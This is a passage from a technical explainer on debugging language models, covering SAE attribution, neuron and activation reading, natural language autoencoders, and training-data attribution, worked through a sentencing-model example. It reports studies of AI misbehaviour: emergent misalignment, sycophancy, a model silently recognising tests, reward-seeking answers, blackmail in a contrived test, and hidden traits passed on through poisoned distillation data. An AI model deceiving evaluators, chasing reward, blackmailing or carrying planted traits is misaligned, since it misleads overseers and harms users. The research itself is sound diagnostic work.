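An SAE for a large model can have about two million features, far too many to test one by one. Researchers at OpenAI had been comparing a model before and after problematic fine-tuning and testing only the features whose activation had changed most. They tested each one by adding its direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and observing the model's behaviour, a method called steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most don't necessarily cause the new behaviour.

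For example, suppose the sentencing model gave the guidance the intended weight of 1/3 until fine-tuning altered the later layers and raised the weight to 5/6. The guidance feature has a strength of 60 both before and after, so its change is zero. The fine-tuning also taught the model a stiffer legal style, which raised a feature for formal language from 0 to 50 without affecting the number of months. An engineer who ranks features by change will put formal language at the top and the guidance at the bottom.

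Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank features by attribution instead. For a feature with direction *d*, at one word of the prompt, the score is

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *a* is the activation at that word, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the log-loss, which rises as the model's answer becomes less probable. The score is therefore an estimate of how much less probable the answer would be if the feature fell to its average level. A feature scores high only if it is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. If we measure the effect in months instead of log-loss and use an average guidance figure of 40, the guidance feature scores 1/3 × 20 = 6.7 before the fine-tuning and 5/6 × 20 = 16.7 after it, while the formal-language feature scores zero.

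They also need only one model. They run the same prompt repeatedly until some answers show the bad behaviour and some don't, then subtract the scores for the good answers from the scores for the bad ones. This mostly cancels out whatever the two answers have in common. They average the difference over the words of the prompt and over many pairs, then steer with the top 100 features as a separate check.

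They tried this on two faulty models. The first had learned from inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. In both models, more of the top 100 features by attribution than of the top 100 by change in activation could steer behaviour towards or away from the fault, and their average effect was larger. This is the result one would hope for, because attribution estimates the causal effect that steering measures.

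The same feature ranked first in both models. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and the words most closely aligned with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

I would expect almost any grader to mark violent or incendiary text as misaligned, and that is what the steered models wrote.

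This makes the 53% figure weaker evidence about the cause of the fault than the attribution scores, which come from answers that the faulty models gave unprompted. But the scores rely on a gradient, as attribution patching does, so they can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

All of this assumes that the SAE has found the right features. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that assumption on their harmful-intent task by comparing probes built from a few SAE features with an ordinary probe. A single feature could not even fit the training prompts. A probe built from about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new collections of prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE probe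 to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

Part of the trouble is that the SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, it scored about 0.05 lower on the new collections, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported a similar result on a wider range of datasets. SAE probes occasionally outperformed simpler methods, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

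A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE, even when the model being studied stays the same. Suppose that one unit in the sentencing model holds the guidance figure, another holds the usual past sentence for the charge, and the two figures agree in 95 of 100 files. An SAE with a separate feature for each figure needs two active features for every file. An SAE with one feature for "both figures" and others for any gap between them needs one active feature when the figures agree and two when they differ, an average of 1.05. Both SAEs rebuild the activations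 perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, but none of its features stands for the guidance alone. If each training file had contained only one of the two figures, the SAE with separate features would have had the lower loss.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a real gap of this kind. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the known biases of a *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training. An SAE trained on general text had features for some of the resulting habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

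Finally, the labels can be wrong. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort the 16,384 Gemma features, using a classifier to extend their judgments to features they had not inspected. They classed 45 to 51% of the features as "well explained". Most of the others were active on passages with no coherent pattern, which is a fault in the SAE, not the labelling. Two features had labels that looked correct until someone compared them. One responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

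The exact percentages deserve little weight, because each researcher reached a final verdict on only about a hundred features by hand, and the classifier that extended those verdicts to other features was often wrong. A more useful finding is that when Kim and colleagues sorted the features by automated score alone, 58% of the incoherent ones in their reference set passed as well explained. Smith and colleagues note that an average score can also hide the problem if a few meaningless features are active on a large share of all text.

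Defenders of SAEs mostly concede that probes perform better, but argue that SAEs are for discovering patterns nobody thought to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They cleaned the data, which improved the ordinary probes too, so the published comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods can also expose such patterns.

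*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later essay from the Google DeepMind team, divides the work in roughly this way. It calls SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery but recommends building a dataset once there is something specific to study. That seems right for debugging. An engineer who already suspects the guidance document has little need for an SAE, but one with a bad output and no suspected cause might find it well worth the effort. Work on SAEs has continued. In June 2026 the Transformer Circuits Thread described an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, which leaves far fewer active features to read. But Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on SAEs, no longer focuses mainly on fully decomposing a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work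 likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Single neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron in a feed-forward module often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the original evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

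Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both contexts it adds "John". The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

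In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and contributions generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped explain why some attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it.

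Other teams reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. If this holds up, an engineer can avoid the cost of training an SAE, its gaps and its dependence on the training text. She would still have to examine many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single "guidance" neuron might account for only one or two of the 30 months.

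### Reading activations as words

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, describes an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it in two steps. The first averages the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, over many positions and a thousand prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*_ℓ,

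where *h* is the activation in the residual stream. The second multiplies a particular activation by *J*_ℓ, then applies the model's own procedure for turning its final activation into scores for every word. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out what the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and not just what it will say next.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The basic lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and largely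 discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Reading activations as sentences

Natural language autoencoders go further and produce whole paragraphs. An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to recreate the activation. It never sees the original. The two train together to reduce the reconstruction loss,

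loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. If the activation contains something that the description leaves out, the reconstructor has to guess, and the loss rises.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, the reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the loss. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through its choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into an activation,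 and each description receives a reward of −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². Training then makes the better descriptions in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable prose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. The initial training on summaries gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. That is impressive for a paragraph of text, but the score doesn't identify what the missing part contained. In the sentencing model, "a criminal case with an official recommendation" might account for most of an activation without including the number 60.

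Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two halves, which had been a concern. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

A harder test of a description is whether the model uses the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference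 was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This steering worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second experiment is less open to that objection. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description made odd answers much more common, although the edit added no numbers. The setup is fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour and the result did not replicate through Anthropic's public service.

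### Invented details

NLAs also produce false claims. One NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims in NLA descriptions against the original text and found that claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. False claims were usually still related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

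This pattern is awkward in the sentencing case, where the theme is obvious and the engineer wants the number. If the NLA reports guidance of 72 months, she can check the document and find that the figure is 60. If it reports four years as the model's own estimate of the right sentence, she has nothing to check it against. The verbaliser is a capable language model that could infer a plausible prison sentence from the rest of the activation, even if the model under study had never computed one.

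Researchers can still test claims about a model's hidden state indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. The NLA descriptions suggested that it did in 4% of ordinary coding conversations and in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. So the descriptions track something real, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

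*Activation oracles* are models trained to answer questions about an activation, so a researcher can ask something direct, such as "What sentence do the facts warrant?", instead of reading an NLA's paragraph. With the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10%, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. These inventions are harder to spot than an NLA's because the question itself suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

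The computation NLAs require also limits their use. Each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, so reading every position in a text becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens, and a long case file could exceed that. Their main use so far has been to suggest hypotheses. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions led investigators to suspect faulty training data.

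### Finding the estimate of the facts

Patching can distinguish the original sentencing model from the one whose estimate of the facts changes with the guidance, but only after the engineer has found where the network represents that estimate.

A probe is the best tool for finding the model's estimate, if she chooses the labels carefully. She should train it on files without guidance, where the model's output equals its estimate, and use those outputs as the labels. If the model stores the estimate in the same way when guidance is present, the probe should then read 24 on the full file in the original model and 51 in the drifting one. It would be a mistake to train the probe on complete files labelled with the sentence an expert thinks the facts deserve. The drifting model has to process the facts before it distorts them, so the probe might pick up the undistorted version and read 24 in both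 models.

SAE attribution could also tell the models apart, but only if the SAE has one feature for the estimate and another for the guidance. With the estimate held fixed, one more month of guidance adds 5/6 of a month to the sentence in the original model and 1/3 of a month in the drifting one. Since the guidance and the estimate tend to rise and fall together in the drifting model, the SAE may well have merged them into one feature. The engineer could avoid that risk by using individual neurons, but would then have to work out which of them jointly represent the estimate.

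The J-lens might list "24" or "51" at a middle layer if the model's vocabulary has single entries for those numbers, but it would not show what the number refers to. An NLA might supply that context, and it could plausibly distinguish "about two years" from "over four years" even if it got the exact figure wrong. She should take the NLA's claim seriously only if it appears at several positions, and then build a probe to measure the figure.

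None of these readings proves that the model uses the estimate it appears to hold. To check, she can overwrite the value the probe found. If the drifting model uses this estimate, changing it from 51 to 24 will lower the output to 24 + (60 − 24)/3 = 36 months, the sentence the designers intended.

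## Tracing an error to the training data

An engineer may know which part of the network carries the guidance figure, and that the figure gets a weight of 5/6, without knowing why training produced that weight. To find out, she can use *training-data attribution*, which estimates, for each training example, what the model would recommend if it had never seen that example.

The direct way to test whether a training example caused an error is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. Testing every example this way would take a million more training runs for a model trained on a million examples. Chance also affects the comparison, because two runs on identical data usually end with different weights if the starting weights or the order of the examples differ. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without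 the example from how this particular model would have behaved if everything else about its training had stayed the same. Someone debugging a deployed model usually wants to know the second.

### Six training cases

Suppose the sentencing model learned *w* from only six past cases. In each case, the guidance was 10 months above what the facts warranted. Five judges followed the guidance and added 10 months, and one ignored it and added nothing. Training minimises the average of ½(10*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the number of months the judge added. The best *w* is the average of *y* divided by 10, which is 5/6. For the defendant whose guidance is 36 months above what the facts warrant, the model outputs 24 + 36 × 5/6 = 54 months.

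An *influence function* estimates the effect of deleting a case without retraining. It calculates how the learned weights would respond if the example counted very slightly less in training, then assumes that full deletion would continue that response in a straight line:

change in output ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇φ(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, θ is the learned weights, φ is the output under study, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on example *z*. *H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient ∇*L* measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would sharply raise the loss on other examples. The gradient ∇φ converts the change in the weights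 into a change in the output.

The example has only one learned weight, *w*, so each of these terms is a single number. For a case where the judge followed the guidance, ∇*L* is 10 × (8.33 − 10) = −16.7. The Hessian is 10² = 100, and ∇φ is 36, the defendant's gap in months. The estimate is therefore 1/6 × 36 × (−16.7)/100 = −1.0 month. For the case where the judge ignored the guidance, ∇*L* is 10 × (8.33 − 0) = 83.3, and the estimate is +5.0 months.

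| Change to the training cases | *w* after retraining | New output | Exact change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one "followed" case | 4/5 | 52.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Delete the "ignored" case | 1 | 60 | +6 | +5 |
| Delete all five "followed" cases | 0 | 24 | −30 | −5 |
| Rewrite one "followed" case as "ignored" | 2/3 | 48 | −6 | −6 |

The first two estimates are a sixth too small because the Hessian still includes the deleted case. With 6,000 cases in the same proportions, that error would be negligible, but deleting one "followed" case would shorten the recommendation by only a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes.

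The third estimate is badly wrong because it adds −1.0 five times, although each deletion increases the effect of the next. The first deletion removes 1.2 months and the fifth removes 18. The fourth estimate is exact because rewriting the judge's decision leaves the Hessian unchanged.

The case in which the judge ignored the guidance has the largest influence. A case's influence here is proportional to the model's error on it, which is 8.3 months for that case and 1.7 months for each of the others. The five cases that taught the model to over-rely on guidance get low scores because the model learned to fit them closely.

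The engineer also has to check what the sign of a score means. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its answer. Other work uses the opposite sign, because some researchers measure the effect of giving an example more weight and others measure the effect of removing it. If she confused the two conventions, she might remove the only judge who resisted the guidance from the training data, and the recommendation would rise to 60 months.

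### From statistics to language models

Influence functions date from the 1970s, when statisticians used them to study how sensitive an estimate is to individual data points. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The immediate obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has to be inverted. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store.

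Another objection, a theoretical one, is that the formula assumes training ended at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them to convergence and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible, but Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result no longer estimates the effect of deleting an example and retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and numerically unstable in deep learning, and inaccurate on larger networks.

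Most later work tried to reduce the computation required. The crudest approximation ignores the Hessian and scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the gradient for the output. TracIn (2020) uses gradients saved at several points during training. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) compresses each gradient with a random projection and averages the results over several versions of the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

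Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. Their method, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian layer by layer as a product of much smaller matrices. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Grosse's team found influence depended mostly on the text's surface features rather than its meaning. Ruis and colleagues later used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. When they asked factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one containing the answer in only 30 to 55% of cases.

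### Accuracy against actual retraining

The usual test of accuracy is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove a random subset of the training data, retrain, and record the model's loss on a test question. They also predict that loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples. They repeat this for many subsets, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, the test assumes that the attribution of a subset is the sum of its members' scores. Because it uses ranks, it also ignores errors of scale. The estimates for deleting single cases in the sentencing example would score 1 despite being a sixth too small.

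Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC often scored below 0.4. Their own method, MAGIC, does not assume that training reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final output with respect to the importance of each example. It begins with the finished model and works backwards:

1. It reloads the weights and the batch of examples from the last training step.
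2. It calculates how the importance of each example in that batch affected the output through that step.
3. It carries the gradient back to the step before and repeats the calculation.
4. At the beginning of the run, it adds up each example's contributions.

MAGIC computes the influence function exactly. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions were also the right size, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by more than a factor of ten. MAGIC was less accurate when the subsets were larger, such as 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line estimate.

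These results are excellent, but they come from random deletions. An engineer would delete the examples she suspects, which probably resemble one another and push the output in the same direction. Deleting all five "followed" cases is an example of this, and a straight-line estimate predicts only a sixth of the effect.

For each output it explains, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. On the image classifier, this was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly rises with the number of outputs, so MAGIC would lose its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs.

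*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to calculate influence scores for large numbers of outputs. A backward pass through training can process a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as a single one, so Chen and colleagues measure a few well-chosen mixtures and estimate each output's scores from those. One version, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the influence scores themselves, and another, SPELL, to predict the results of retraining. Each outperformed existing methods at its own task on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. Even one such pass through the entire training of a frontier model would require too much computation, so for now exact influence is practical only for fine-tuning and for small models.

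### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

Someone debugging a model may care more about finding the examples that taught it a particular habit than about predicting its loss. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether three influence methods could find such examples. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and matching models on the same text with every instance of one grammatical pattern or fact removed. If only the model trained on the full text got the relevant test item right, it had probably learned the answer from the removed text. They then checked whether the influence methods ranked that text highly.

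On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with subject, model size and method. An example without the pattern may still have influenced the model, because language models can learn a construction from related ones. Dai and colleagues found that removing such indirect but influential sentences reduced accuracy on grammar more than removing the same number of random sentences. An engineer may therefore be unable to tell a useful indirect example from an irrelevant one just by reading it.

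Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's figure to almost zero. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, but invented names are easy to search for, whereas a common word such as "guidance" would match nearly every document in a collection of sentencing files.

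Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the same effect that gives the "followed" cases low scores. The gradient of the standard loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the correct word. If training has raised *p* to 0.99, that word's gradient is scaled down by a factor of 100, even if the word states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then obscures this small gradient with the gradients of irrelevant words.

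They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which removes the factor of 1 − *p*, and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method originally found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the new loss alone, 30% with the top ten words alone, and 100% with both. On a separate benchmark, the new loss also improved predictions of what retraining would do by a factor of up to 4.9.

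The choice of output also affects which training examples attribution retrieves. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution for any behaviour that researchers can express as a differentiable function of the weights, so the target doesn't have to be the loss on one answer. An engineer who attributes the loss on a sentencing recommendation may retrieve examples about prisons or legal prose. If she wants to explain why the recommendation depends on the guidance, she would do better to attribute the difference between the recommendations with guidance of 60 and guidance of 30, which measures that dependence directly.

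### Reading the data instead

A much simpler approach is to have a language model read the training examples and flag the suspicious ones. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say in *GhostBusters* that this can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. It would work in the six-case example, since anyone can see which judges imposed the recommended sentence. An influence function could not improve on the list of flagged cases, but it would still help estimate how much each case contributed.

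Reading the training examples is much less useful when they show no sign of the trait they pass on. This can happen in *distillation*, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built datasets that carry a hidden trait in this way. The trait survived 11 attempts to clean the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

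In November 2026, Rosser and colleagues used these datasets to test methods for finding and removing such a trait. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, describes the experiments. A teacher model was told to favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK while answering ordinary prompts, and a filter removed any overt references. A student model trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Both models were copies of Gemma 3 12B, and each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart.

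Rosser and colleagues' method GradDiff searches for the hidden trait without a description of it. It labeled the four datasets US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. None of these labels describes the trait exactly, but "devotional language" would show an investigator where to look next. A rival method, ActDiff, produced labels less clearly connected to the trait.

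Removing the trait is a separate problem, and for this one the investigators knew which trait to look for. MAGIC and a language-model judge were the strongest methods overall, but the judge did much worse when the researchers could replace only 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean twins. SwapMagic, a new variant of MAGIC, did best. The table also shows the reverse experiment, in which the researchers replaced half of a clean dataset with poisoned answers. Each figure is how often the student mentioned the favoured subject.

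| How the researchers chose the answers | 1% of poisoned answers replaced (63% before) | Half of clean answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

A random half of the poisoned answers had no effect, while the half that SwapMagic chose had slightly more effect than the full set. The trait was therefore concentrated in some of the answers, though the judge could not identify which. But Rosser and colleagues call the testbed unrealistically favourable, because the effect of a data change on training is unusually easy to estimate there. The methods were slow and expensive, and early attempts in more realistic settings failed. An engineer should first have a language model read the data, and turn to attribution if the model finds nothing or if removing what it flags doesn't help.

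### When many examples share the cause

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described faults that persisted after the most obvious examples of them were removed from the training data. One was date confusion, in which Gemini 3 Flash doubted that the year was 2026. Another was a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from the training set of another model, Olmo 3. Both faults appeared when a more advanced Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's training data.

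The researchers then varied the answers to the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts caused date confusion. Using Olmo's answers for them and Gemini's for the rest prevented it, but the confusion remained when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other answers. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

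This resembles self-repair inside a network, and the team likens the swap to activation patching and the deletion to zero ablation. Attribution methods mostly simulate small deletions, so they suit faults that depend on a few particular examples. If any sufficiently large part of the data would produce the fault, every example can get a score near zero. The six-case example has a milder form of this problem, since rewriting one "followed" case has five times the effect of deleting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning by comparing the effects of deleting, emphasising or rewriting the examples that influence functions select.

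One explanation for such diffuse effects is *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs whose content is unrelated to it. In the two models studied in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, training on the teacher's outputs gradually taught the student a single direction in its activations that produced the trait. If thousands of examples each push the student slightly in that direction, no single example is responsible for the trait. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this explains the Gemini faults, because the Gemini teacher and student began training from different weights.

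An example's effect also depends on the rest of the data. Deleting the "ignored" case adds 6 months when the other five judges followed the guidance, but deleting an identical case would add only 1.2 months if four of those five had ignored it too. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden fault when combined with clean examples. Someone who inspected either set separately could conclude that it was harmless.

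### Several stages of training

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of general text and then fine-tune it in several stages. MAGIC can attribute an output only to data used after its starting point, which may be a partly trained model. Suppose the sentencing model learned *w* = 5/6 from general legal text, and its developers then fine-tuned it on cases in which the guidance always matched the facts. Those cases have no gradient with respect to *w*, so MAGIC would give them all a score of zero. The ordinary influence formula would fail because the Hessian would also be zero and have no inverse.

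The zeros would be correct, since the fine-tuning cases didn't cause the fault, but the engineer couldn't use them to find the earlier text that did. She could at least find out which training stage caused the fault by keeping the base model and replacing the fine-tuning data, as Google DeepMind did. If the fault persists, it probably came from the earlier training, or the new data doesn't settle how the model should behave and the model falls back on what it learned before. In the Gemini experiments, new answers removed date confusion and blackmail, so the original fine-tuning answers were mostly responsible. A third fault, expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly said the model was wrong, weakened when the prompts changed but depended little on who had written the answers.

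Errors are harder still to trace in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and the rewards they receive. If a grader gave higher rewards to recommendations closer to the guidance, the sentencing model would drift towards *w* = 1, even if every case file were accurate and no example showed a judge following the guidance. The cause would be the scoring rule, which is not in the dataset. Deleting one attempt would achieve little, because the model would soon produce another like it and receive the same reward.

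Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring these pressures directly. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how features of the training process make a trait more or less common. For the sentencing model, the engineer would compare the rewards for attempts that stayed close to the guidance with those for attempts that departed from it.

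## Correcting the model without retraining it

Once an engineer has some idea where an error comes from, she can try to correct it by changing the input, instructing the model differently, altering its activations as it runs, or editing its weights. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) recommends trying repairs in roughly this order, because the earlier ones take less work and are easier to undo. The later ones also require her to know more about the network.

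### Changing the input

The simplest repair is to delete the input that causes the error. The engineer needs only a counterfactual test showing that the input affects the output. Deletion works well for an input that should have no effect, such as a docket number. But deleting the sentencing guidance gives a sentence of 24 months, which is 12 months too short.

She could reword the document instead. If it recommended 38.4 months, the model would output 24 + 5/6 × 14.4 = 36, as the designers intended. But she can calculate the 38.4 only if she already knows that the facts warrant 24 months, and then she hardly needs the model. Any reasons the model wrote would also cite a recommendation that nobody made.

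A better option is to run the file with and without the guidance and blend the two outputs:

0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 24 = 36.

The 0.4 is the intended slope divided by the measured one, (1/3)/(5/6). The blend requires no access to the network's internals, and it works even if the guidance distorts the model's reading of the facts, because one of the two runs never includes the guidance. It doubles the computation and works only for outputs that can be averaged. It also assumes that the slope is the same in every file. In a file where the slope was 1/2, the blend would give 31.2 months.

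Some errors can be corrected by adding a missing input. Zavattari and colleagues studied small language models working as agents, which had to either act on a request or ask a clarifying question. Three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again in 45 to 67% of episodes. The surrounding software had left the model's own question out of the next prompt. When the researchers put it back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested. Editing the weights instead might have produced a model that never asks twice, even when it should.

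### Instructing the model to discount it

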